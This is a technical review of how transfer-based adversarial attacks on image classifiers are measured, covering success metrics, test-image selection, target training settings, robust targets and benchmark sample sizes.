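Against a single target, if r is the same for every attack, e rises linearly with s, so both measures rank the attacks in the same order. Averaging over several targets can change the order, because the adversarial error rate weights each target's s by 1 − c. Suppose two targets have clean errors of 5% and 25%. Attack P has conditional success rates of 60% and 40% on them, and attack Q has 45% and 56%. Q has the higher average conditional success, at 50.5% against 50.0%. P has the higher average adversarial error, at 58.5% against 57.4%, because it is stronger on the more accurate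 target. Reversals like this require attacks with similar averages and targets of very different accuracy.

Adversarial error rates are less reliable for comparing targets. An attack that fools 5% of correctly classified images would produce an adversarial error rate of 10.5% on Wu and colleagues' DenseNet and 26.9% on their LeNet.

A less accurate target is not always easier to fool, though. Gubri and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 architecture using I-FGSM with a budget of 4/255 and one network of each of the other four architectures as surrogates. They counted only images that the target classified correctly, and fooled a PreResNet-110 (93.3% accurate) on 87.0% of them but the VGG-16 (83.7% accurate) on only 45.0%. Adversarial error rates with r = 0, which also count the target's ordinary mistakes, would be 87.9% and 54.0%. The gap would narrow by about a fifth because the VGG-16 makes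 more of those mistakes.

### Definitions of success

Papers use the terms "success rate", "fooling rate" and "transferability" for different quantities. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for one measure and defines it using only images that the model first classified correctly. Other papers calculate an error rate over all images.

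An invented example shows how the definitions differ. An attacker alters 1,000 images on one surrogate and tries them on one target.

| Before the attack | Images | Target wrong afterwards | Surrogate wrong afterwards | Both wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 880 | 440 | 800 | 430 |
| Only the surrogate right | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| Only the target right | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
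| Neither right | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| All images | 1,000 | 544 | 920 | 534 |

The target misclassified 90 images before the attack, so its clean error is 9%. The attack corrected six of those. Suppose that ten of the 84 that stayed wrong changed from one wrong label to another.

The simplest measure is the adversarial error rate, which Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues define over all the adversarial examples. In their experiments on shared training data, Richards and colleagues subtracted the clean error from this rate to get the drop in accuracy. With r = 0, the drop equals (1 − c)s, so it cannot exceed the target's original accuracy. An attack that always succeeds therefore scores 77 points against a LeNet with 77% accuracy and 94 points against a DenseNet with 94% accuracy.

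*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* reports the target's accuracy on the altered images. This is 1 − e, so the target's mistakes on clean images affect it just as they affect the adversarial error rate, e. The reason given is that a reasonable success rate often requires images that every target classifies correctly before they are altered, so adding a target later would mean choosing the images again. Reporting accuracy avoids this, but a new target's ordinary mistakes then lower its score, while the original ten targets make none on the chosen images.

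Zheng and colleagues' formal definition of transfer counts the images on which the target's answer changes. This leaves out existing mistakes that stay the same, but it counts a corrected mistake or a change from one wrong answer to another as a success.

The conditional success rate divides by the number of images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Gubri and colleagues used it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, selecting the correctly classified test images separately for each target. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) uses the same 1,000 correctly classified images in every CIFAR-10 experiment. With three targets, as in that test, an evaluator needs to specify whether one or all three must classify an image correctly for it to be included.

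Other definitions depend on the surrogate as well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, divides the number of images that both models misclassify by the total number of images. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports what share of the images that fool the surrogate also fool the target, and lists it next to the ordinary error rate. Yu and colleagues call this share their fooling rate. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which studies networks that detect edited photographs, divides the success rate on the target by the success rate on the surrogate. That ratio can exceed 1 if the surrogate is harder to fool than the target.

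| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images the target misclassifies, out of all images | 544 / 1,000 | 54.4% |
| The same, minus the clean error | (544 − 90) / 1,000 | 45.4 points |
| Images on which the target's answer changes | (460 + 6 + 10) / 1,000 | 47.6% |
| New mistakes, out of images the target first got right | 460 / 910 | 50.5% |
| New mistakes, out of images both models first got right | 440 / 880 | 50.0% |
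| Images both models misclassify, out of all images | 534 / 1,000 | 53.4% |
| Images that fool both models, out of those that fool the surrogate (surrogate first right) | 466 / 840 | 55.5% |
| The same, with both models first right (TREND) | 430 / 800 | 53.8% |
| Target's error rate divided by the surrogate's | 54.4 / 92.0 | 0.59 |

The same attack on the same two networks scores from 45.4 to 59, depending on the metric. A researcher who compares a new attack's fooling rate with an older attack's accuracy drop could report a ten-point improvement where none exists.

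### The TREND metric

Ravikumar and colleagues wanted a measure that would fairly compare pairs of networks that differed in accuracy. They pointed out that accuracy affects a raw count of transferred images in two ways. A more accurate surrogate gives the attacker more correctly classified images to work on, and a more accurate target gives more correct answers that the attack can change.

Their metric starts from the test images that both networks classify correctly. The attacker alters these images on the surrogate. Let f_ss be the number that fool the surrogate and f_st the number of those that also fool the target. The metric is

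$$TM=\frac{f_{st}}{f_{ss}},$$

a number between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, for pairs of ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, PGD produced an average of 9,085 images that fooled the surrogate. Of these, 8,166 also fooled the target, so TM was about 0.90. DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change just large enough to fool the surrogate, produced almost as many images (8,961), but only 495 of them transferred, for a TM of about 0.06.

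Ravikumar and colleagues designed TM to find networks that don't share weaknesses, and it suits that purpose. It can mislead an evaluator who uses it to rank attacks, however, because it leaves out images that fail to fool the surrogate. On the VGG-11 networks that the team trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, PGD fooled the surrogate on only 3,288 images on average, and 1,681 of them transferred. TM was 0.52, which could be misread to mean that the attack fooled the target half the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the same kind of surrogate on 8,277 images, so both networks must have classified at least that many correctly. PGD's transferred images made up at most about 20% of those correctly classified images.

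In a real transfer attack, the attacker can submit every altered image or only those that fooled the surrogate. TM describes the second attacker only when it is reported with f_ss, because that attacker could have ten images to submit or 9,000.

Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that TM does not account for perturbation size. They argue that testing one size is enough in most cases, because TM only rises as the attack gets stronger. But the rising TM curves of two pairs of networks can still cross, so the pair with the higher TM at one perturbation size may have the lower TM at another.

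The paper's main table also contains a slip. For one version of the Carlini and Wagner attack on VGG-11, it lists 8,055 images that fooled the surrogate and 8,473 that transferred, but by definition the second number can't exceed the first. The two numbers are probably in the wrong columns, since swapping them gives 95.1%, in line with the rate printed next to them.

### Which images each method leaves out

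Every method that removes clean mistakes also changes the test set. Selecting images separately for each target discards few of them, but the targets are then tested on different images. Gubri and colleagues, for example, used about 9,330 CIFAR-10 images for the PreResNet-110 and 8,370 for the VGG-16. The selection also unbalances the classes, because networks make more mistakes on some classes than on others. *SAIPAS* calculates a fooling rate for each class and averages them, so that a class with few remaining images counts as much as any other.

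The alternative is to keep only images that all the targets get right. All the scores then refer to the same images, and a target's clean mistakes can't affect them. The cost is a smaller and easier test set. If c_t is the clean error of target t, the share of images that remains is at least 1 minus the sum of all the clean errors, and at most 1 minus the largest of them:

$$1-\sum_t c_t\;\le\;\text{share kept}\;\le\;1-\max_t c_t.$$

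For the three MNIST targets of Gubri and colleagues, the filter has little effect, since at least 96.4% of the test set remains. On CIFAR-10, with one target of average accuracy from each of the five architectures that Bose and colleagues used, between 47.8% and 86.9% of the test set remains. If the networks made their mistakes independently, 57.5% would remain.

Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the proportion is probably higher than that. In the results of Ravikumar and colleagues, each ResNet-18 was wrong on about 667 test images. If both networks in a pair were right on about 9,085 images, at least one was wrong on about 915, and both were wrong on about 667 + 667 − 915 = 419. Two networks with the same architecture therefore had more than 60% of their mistakes in common.

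The effect is much larger on ImageNet. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only the validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, which left 19,025 images, or 38% of the set. Two of the networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, were old or very small designs.

Images that some network misclassifies tend to be unclear or unusual, and other networks are likely to classify them correctly only by a small margin. Excluding them removes many of the images that an attack could flip most easily. The conditional success rate on the remaining images will therefore usually be lower than on all the images that a given target classifies correctly, and it will tend to fall as the evaluator adds targets.

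Even so, some of the remaining images are easier to attack than others. Ozbulak and colleagues applied ordinary noise and contrast changes to their 19,025 images, within the same per-pixel limit as their attacks. For 9,615 images, at least one of the seven networks changed its prediction. Attacks that started from these fragile images transferred far more often than those that started from the other 9,410. This suggests a second baseline besides clean error. The evaluator can add random noise of size ε to the images and count how many of an attack's successes the noise alone also produces.

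Filtering images on the surrogates alone can leave the targets' clean mistakes in the count. Yu and colleagues filtered this way, so the eleven of their 18 targets that were not surrogates could still misclassify some of the images before any attack. Those mistakes count as successful transfers unless the attack happens to correct them. This may partly explain why the spiking networks, which were all among the eleven, looked weak. Converting an ordinary network into a spiking one can reduce its accuracy, and even plain PGD from a ResNet-50 was counted as fooling one of them on 53.8% of images.

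Counting only images that fooled the surrogate, by contrast, makes the test set depend on the attack. A weak attack may fool the surrogate only on fragile images, which transfer easily, while a strong one may also fool it on harder images and so have a lower ratio. Two attacks with the same fooling rate may therefore have been scored on quite different images.

For most CIFAR-10 benchmarks, the best main measure excludes, separately for each target, the clean images that target misclassifies. This keeps most of the test set and lets the evaluator add a target without recalculating the older scores. To compare targets with one another, the evaluator can repeat the calculation on the images that all of them classify correctly.

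### Is there a defensible threshold?

On MNIST, 98% accuracy is a reasonable minimum. Every MNIST network in the table of published accuracies meets it, including simple fully connected ones, and so do the robust targets of Bose and colleagues, at 98.2% to 99.3%. The minimum also limits how much a target's ordinary mistakes can inflate an attack's score. Clean error can add at most c to the score, which is no more than 2 points for a target that meets the minimum.

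The same argument fails on CIFAR-10, because keeping the inflation below 2 points would again require 98% accuracy, and none of the CIFAR-10 targets in the table reaches that. An accuracy threshold can exclude broken networks, but the evaluator still has to remove the clean mistakes by conditional counting.

No single accuracy threshold works well for the CIFAR-10 networks. A threshold of 90% would exclude LeNet, both of Gubri and colleagues' VGGs, and three of Bose and colleagues' five groups, judged by average accuracy. It would also exclude all of Bose and colleagues' robust targets, whose accuracies range from 78.5% to 87.2%, because training a network to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. A threshold of 80% would admit nearly all the networks, including a VGG-16 that is nine points less accurate than a similar network trained by someone else.

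A better rule would compare each target's accuracy with what its architecture normally achieves under the same kind of training, and might require the target to come within three percentage points of that figure. This would admit a properly trained LeNet and reject a badly trained VGG, while robust targets would be compared with other robustly trained networks. The three-point margin is a judgement, since none of these papers tested how an attack's score changes with the threshold.

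The evaluator should set the rule for choosing targets before running any attack and apply it to images held out from the training set, as Ravikumar and colleagues did when choosing which weights to keep. Choosing targets by their accuracy on the test images would favour networks that happened to do well on the images the attacker will alter.

Discarding networks that miss the accuracy threshold can bias the results. Bose and colleagues' ResNet-18 copies averaged 86.9% accuracy, with a spread of ±4.0 points (two standard deviations). A threshold of 87% would have removed about half of them, and the results would have covered only the more successful training runs. If many copies of an architecture fail, it is better to fix the training method and retrain them all than to keep the few that pass.

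Conditional counting still requires an accuracy threshold. The network that always answers "cat" is right on the 1,000 cat images, and no attack can change its answer. Its conditional success rate is therefore 0%, and a network that had seemed 90% vulnerable now seems perfectly robust. A half-trained network is a less extreme case because it may classify only the clearest images correctly. Its conditional score would then be based on those images alone and give little evidence of how a finished network would respond.

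A weak target also affects every other target's score if the evaluator keeps only images that all targets classify correctly. Adding Wu and colleagues' LeNet to a group of 94%-accurate networks would cap the shared test set at 76.9% of the images, and the other targets would no longer be tested on the harder images that LeNet misclassifies.

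## How does the way a target was trained change the result?

Two CIFAR-10 targets can share an architecture, a training set and a clean accuracy and still respond very differently to the same attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18s that differed only in routine training settings. Three of them had 84% clean accuracy, so a clean-accuracy threshold would not separate them. Under the same transfer attack, their accuracy fell to 49%, 8% and 4%. Assuming the attack corrected no existing mistakes, it succeeded on about 42%, 90% and 95% of the images each network had originally classified correctly.

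### Ordinary training settings

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer takes a small batch of training images, works out which change to the weights would lower the loss, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats. Zimmer and Karame varied four settings that control these steps:

- The learning rate sets the length of each step (0.0001 to 0.4, with a default of 0.1).
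- Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step (0.000001 to 0.01, default 0.0005).
- Momentum sets how much of the earlier steps carries over into the next one (0.8 to 0.99, default 0.9). The momentum attack applies the same idea to images.
- The batch size is the number of images per step (32 to 2,048, default 128).

They changed one setting at a time and averaged results over three training runs. Their transfer attack used ten surrogates of various architectures at once, all trained with the default settings. For comparison, they ran Square Attack, a query-based attack, with 500 queries per image. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. The table shows selected results for single networks.

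| Setting changed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.008 | 84% | 8% | 16% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

Lowering the learning rate made the network much harder to fool with transfer attacks but easier to fool with query attacks. Small differences in the last column mean little, because results under the default settings ranged from 26% to 34% across the study.

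Zimmer and Karame conclude that lower learning rates, weight decay and momentum, and larger batches, protect against transfer attacks. For single networks, the evidence doesn't support this conclusion about momentum. Accuracy under the transfer attack was 0% at every momentum value from 0.8 to 0.95 and improved only at the highest value tested.

The paper's largest effects, 64 points for transfer attacks and 28 for query attacks, appear in a group of three networks that each trained on a different third of the data and averaged their outputs. Cutting the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 raised this group's accuracy under transfer attacks from 2% to 66% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 83%. Splitting the data also made a large difference at the default learning rate, where seven networks trained on separate parts of the data kept 63% accuracy as a group, compared with 0% for seven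 trained on all of it.

On ImageNet, Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transfer from 11% to 21%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 56%. Accuracy under transfer also rose on CIFAR-10, with a larger gain and a smaller drop in clean accuracy.

### Why a low learning rate reduces transfer

Training with a high learning rate usually ends in a broad minimum of the loss, because large steps tend to jump out of narrow ones. Training with a low learning rate can settle in a narrow minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss sharply.

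A network that is sensitive to changes in its weights also tends to be sensitive to changes in its input. Zimmer and Karame checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images by measuring the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the pixels change. They call a network with high curvature "less smooth", and found that curvature rose as the learning rate fell.

The gradients of a less smooth target point in different directions from the surrogate's. Zimmer and Karame measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients on all 10,000 test images. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the median similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and close to 0 for those trained at the lowest.

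To see why this matters, suppose the attacker moves the image by a small step δ along the surrogate's gradient. If g_t is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_t\approx g_t\cdot\delta=\|g_t\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta.$$

A step with a similarity of 0.25 does a quarter of the damage of a perfectly aligned step of the same length, and a step with a similarity of 0 does almost none. A query attack doesn't depend on this alignment because it uses the target's own responses. If the target is less smooth, a smaller change to the image is often enough to make it misclassify.

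Zimmer and Karame also offer a theoretical upper limit on the chance that an example transfers. It adds a term for the surrogate to a term for the target. The target's term is

$$\frac{\xi_t}{\ell_t-\varepsilon B_t\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right)-\sigma_t\varepsilon^2},$$

where ξ_t is the target's average loss on ordinary data, ℓ_t its smallest loss for any wrong label, B_t its largest gradient, σ_t its largest curvature and S the highest similarity between the two models' gradients. Here ε limits the overall length of the perturbation, and the denominator must be positive.

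They state that this limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. But a larger σ_t shrinks the denominator, which raises the limit unless S drops enough to compensate. Even a drop from perfect alignment to none lowers the factor in brackets only from 2 to about 1.71. The measurements therefore support the explanation better than the formula does.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the target being unlike the surrogates. All ten surrogates were trained with the default learning rate. An attacker might do better by training some of them with a low one, but Zimmer and Karame did not test this.

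### What to record about each target

An evaluator should record the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate and how it changes during training, the weight decay, momentum and batch size, any data augmentation such as random crops and flips, the number of epochs (passes through the data), and the rule for stopping early.

These settings interact, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine the result. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations for settings that resist both kinds of attack. For a single network, they chose a learning rate of 0.129, which is above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and very little weight decay. The network had 87% accuracy on clean images and 51% under the transfer attack. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was about a sixth of the default, and earlier research had linked a low ratio to narrow valleys.

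Some optimisers have no fixed learning rate to report. For example, Bose and colleagues trained their ordinary targets with a line search, which chooses the length of each step during training. An evaluator who uses a line search should publish its settings, and preferably the training code and final weights.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training deliberately makes a network resistant. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

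$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network for each batch, then updates the weights using the altered images. Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient calculations to the one each update already needs, so training takes roughly eight times as long as standard training.

Adversarial training protects against both transfer and query attacks. In Zimmer and Karame's comparison, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 86% clean accuracy and kept 69% under transfer attacks and 68% under query attacks. Their best-tuned ordinary network, with nearly the same clean accuracy, kept 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks.

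Robust networks used to have noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, but some no longer do. RobustBench lists CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies of 92% to 95% that still classify 68% to 70% of images correctly under strong white-box attacks. Several were trained on millions of extra synthetic images or combine a robust network with an ordinary one.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced, trains a network with adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks. The network can't weaken these examples just by making its own gradients misleading. For MNIST, Bose and colleagues trained each of their architectures A to D for 12 epochs with examples made on the other three. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 50 epochs with examples made on two architectures chosen at random from three others.

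### The hidden networks of the Mądry challenges

In 2017, Mądry's group invited other researchers to attack its robust networks, with one challenge for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10. For each challenge, the group published the target's architecture and training code, along with another trained network, but kept the target's weights secret. Entrants altered the test images within the usual budget and sent them in. The group ran these images through the target and published its accuracy.

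AdvGAN, an attack that trains a generator to make the perturbations, achieved the lowest accuracy on the black-box leaderboard of MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), 92.76%. Tramèr's entry ran PGD on three independently trained robust copies of the network and reduced the accuracy to 93.54%. On the leaderboard of MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the lowest accuracy was 63.39%, from PGD on the public robust network. This is an error rate of 36.6%, close to the 35.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with a separate robust copy as the surrogate.

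At first, nobody could tune an attack on the challenges by inspecting the target. But each challenge had only one target, and the organisers released its weights in October 2017 for MNIST and in December for CIFAR-10.

Bose and colleagues later attacked the released Mądry networks using only ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, even AEG reached an error rate of only 21.6%, while the leaderboard attack reached 36.6% with plain PGD. The leaderboard attack probably did better mostly because it used a robust surrogate.

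### "Robust" covers very different targets

Bose and colleagues tested five robust networks on each dataset, four trained with ensemble adversarial training and one from the Mądry challenges. The table gives error rates in percent. Each attacker knew the target's architecture, except in two of the attacks on Inception-v3 (input diversity and TID), which used a Wide ResNet surrogate.

| Robust target | Clean | Momentum | Input diversity | TID-Attack | AEG |
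|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 0.8 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| MNIST, B | 0.7 | 20.7 | 22.8 | 8.5 | 50.0 |
| MNIST, C | 0.8 | 73.8 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, D | 1.8 | 84.4 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, Mądry | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.6 | 33.1 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 12.8 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 41.4 |
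| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 42.2 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 12.9 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 21.6 |

On MNIST, AEG produces error rates from 5.9% to 86.7% across five target networks. Clean accuracy barely predicts this variation. Four of the networks misclassified between 0.7% and 0.8% of unaltered images, but AEG raised their error rates to 5.9%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The average over all five, 57.5%, is a poor guide to the Mądry network's error rate.

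Robust training also changed which attack looked best. When ResNet-18 was both the surrogate and an ordinarily trained target, the momentum attack caused a 74.6% error rate and TID-Attack caused 26.5%. Against the robust ResNet-18, the momentum attack's error rate fell to 17.6%, barely above the clean error, while TID-Attack's rose to 33.1%.

Bose and colleagues had the resources to train only one robust network per architecture, so it is unclear whether B resisted better than C because of its design or because of a lucky training run. The paper is also inconsistent about repeated attacks. The main text reports averages over five runs for attacks with a random element, but according to the appendix, repeating the runs required too much computation.

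*RobustBlack* tests a broader set of defences, with nine robust ImageNet models and a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of its attacks, LGV, continues training the surrogate with a high learning rate and attacks the series of networks this produces. LGV changed the target's answer on about 90% of images when the target was an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 2.9% when it was a robust ResNet-50. The momentum attack changed the robust model's answer on 1.7% of images.

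Resistance to white-box attacks did not always predict resistance to transfer attacks. The model that ranked second against white-box attacks combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older networks with plain adversarial training. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the ordinary network, which resembles the surrogates that most attacks use.

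### Should the surrogate be robust too?

*RobustBlack* compares an ordinary and a robust WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates, with larger groups for attacks that need several surrogates. Using robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones lowered success by an average of 35.2 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50 target, but raised it by 6.4 points against robust targets. For example, the success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a robust Swin transformer.

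Gradient alignment seems to explain this as well. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. But *RobustBlack* describes adversarial training as smoothing the loss, whereas Zimmer and Karame found that less smooth targets resist transfer better. Apparently a target can be poorly aligned with an ordinary surrogate either because the target's loss is rougher or because robust training has changed what it responds to, so smoothness alone doesn't predict resistance.

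*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks on a much larger collection of targets. Its CIFAR-10 tests used 12 ordinary and 66 robust targets, all 10,000 test images and a budget of 8/255. Its ImageNet tests used 68 ordinary and 17 robust targets, 5,000 images and a budget of 4/255. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained robust versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. Its main transfer test used eight surrogates and 16 targets, with each group split evenly between ordinary and robust models, and 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255.

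The table gives average error rates in percent. The robust surrogate of Fenaux and colleagues is the one with median white-box robustness.

| Study and targets | Clean | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, robust | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
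| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, robust | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, ordinary | 21.7 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, robust | 35.7 | 51.9 | 86.8 |

In all three studies, robust surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did much worse in *RobustBlack* and in Fenaux and colleagues' study, but somewhat better in Awad and colleagues' study.

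The strength of the robust training may explain some of this. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks on perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack budget. *RobustBlack* notes that earlier research found benefits from mildly robust surrogates, and that its own surrogates were far more robust. However, Fenaux and colleagues also tried their least robust defended surrogates, which did no better against ordinary targets than the median ones. They also found no consistent link between a surrogate's white-box robustness and its success against robust CIFAR-10 targets.

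Similar architectures may explain another part. In Awad and colleagues' results, ordinary surrogates did better than robust ones when the ordinary target was a larger network from the same family, such as a DenseNet-121 surrogate with a DenseNet-201 target. The only ordinary target in *RobustBlack*'s surrogate test was a ResNet, closely related to its main surrogate. Similarity can't explain the results of Fenaux and colleagues, who tested 68 ordinary ImageNet targets. The three studies also used different attacks and budgets, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

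### What an attacker gains from knowing

An attacker who learns that a target is robust can switch to a robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much this knowledge helps, comparing a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first.

The table gives the target's error rate on CIFAR-10 when they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box attacks, on the surrogate.

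| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 13.9% |
| Robust | 16.6% | 25.1% |

If the defender announces a robust target, the attacker uses a robust surrogate and causes a 25.1% error rate. If the choice stays secret, the defender can use an ordinary target about 12% of the time, so the attacker can't be sure which surrogate will work best. If both sides play optimally, the expected error rate is then 24.0%, about one percentage point lower than when the attacker knows the target is robust.

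That was the largest gain for any attack. Knowledge helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, usually by less than half a point. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The gain is small because the defender should nearly always use a robust target, and an attacker can work that out without being told. Using the wrong surrogate makes a much bigger difference. Attackers limited to ordinary surrogates could cause an error rate of at most 16.9% on the robust CIFAR-10 targets, compared with 29.5% for attackers who could also use a robust surrogate. A benchmark that tests robust targets only with ordinary surrogates therefore makes these targets look safer than they are.

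### Should ordinary and robust targets share an average?

Ordinary and robust targets should not share a main score because, as with a mix of architectures, the result would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator included. Two of the CIFAR-10 attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested show this: LGV with ordinary surrogates, and VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack, with a robust surrogate.

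| | LGV, ordinary surrogate | VNI-FGSM, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary targets | 98.4% | 29.8% |
| 66 robust targets | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Average over all 78 targets | 28.1% | 29.5% |
| Average with each group counted equally | 56.9% | 29.6% |

VNI-FGSM is slightly ahead in the average over all 78 targets, but LGV leads by 27 points when the two groups are weighted equally.

Averaging the results for ordinary and robust targets makes sense only if the mix of targets represents a real population, such as the models an attacker expects to meet, and the evaluator can justify the proportions. Otherwise, the two kinds of target need separate scores, each with results for both kinds of surrogate. The robust score should also come with a result for every defence, because an average over "robust" targets can be uninformative, as it is for the MNIST networks of Bose and colleagues.

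## How many target models and test images are enough?

A benchmark score is an estimate that will change if the experiment is repeated with other networks and images. Evaluators usually have too few target architectures rather than too few images. Many CIFAR-10 benchmarks have fewer than ten architectures, while the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each have 10,000 images.

### What can change when the experiment is repeated

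At least five things can move the score:

- The test images. Some are much easier to push across a class boundary than others.
- The training instances. Two copies of a ResNet-18 that start from different random weights end up with slightly different boundaries.
- The target architectures.
- The surrogate, which also has an architecture and a random seed.
- The attack's own randomness. Input diversity resizes images at random, for example, and AEG trains a generator that starts from random weights.

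Bose and colleagues list in an appendix what each of their experiments varied. Their test with separate training splits varied both the surrogate and the targets. Their test on unfamiliar architectures used several copies of each target but only one surrogate per architecture. Their test on robust targets used one copy of each target. They did not measure the effect of choosing other test images in any of the three tests.

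An attack's random seed can affect results more on some datasets than on others. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains a generator against a VGG-16 and tests it on classifiers for several datasets. Over five runs with different seeds, accuracy under attack ranged from 56.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 57.4% to 62.0% on an aircraft dataset. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), a paper on a query attack, repeats its method with three seeds on all eleven targets and reports the spread.

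A new surrogate seed can change the outcome for many individual images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Matching examples from the two had the same outcome on 80% of trials, but mostly because so many examples fooled no target. Among the rest, agreement was 27%. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) found that even when one surrogate clearly beat the others, it was the best choice for only about 60% of images.

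### Why more images cannot replace more models

Suppose an evaluator attacks N images from one surrogate and tests the same altered images on M targets. The variance of the average score is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{MN}.$$

The first term reflects how much targets differ in overall vulnerability, and the second how much images differ in difficulty. The third, the residual, reflects chance variation specific to each pair of image and network. Adding images shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

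The table uses invented but realistic variances of 20, 1,500 and 700 squared percentage points. It gives the standard error, which is the square root of the total.

| | 256 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 targets | 3.4 points | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 targets | 2.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

With four targets, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images barely reduces the standard error, which would not fall below 2.2 points even with unlimited images. Twenty targets with 1,000 images give a smaller standard error than four with 10,000, and require half as many predictions.

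The first term disappears if the evaluator makes a claim only about the networks tested, as in a leaderboard for nine named models. The term is still needed for claims about CIFAR-10 classifiers in general, because those claims also cover untested models.

If the targets are copies of one architecture, differences between images can account for most of the variation in attack success. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, which used 100 VGG-19 targets, the average example fooled 36% of the copies. The standard deviation across examples was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.48 for that average. Most examples therefore fooled nearly all the copies or nearly none, and differences between examples made up about 88% of the total variance. On MNIST, where the average example fooled 8% of the copies, these differences made up about 44%.

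### How much error the images leave

For a single target, the 95% margin of error on a success rate p is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

| Images | Margin at 90% success | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |
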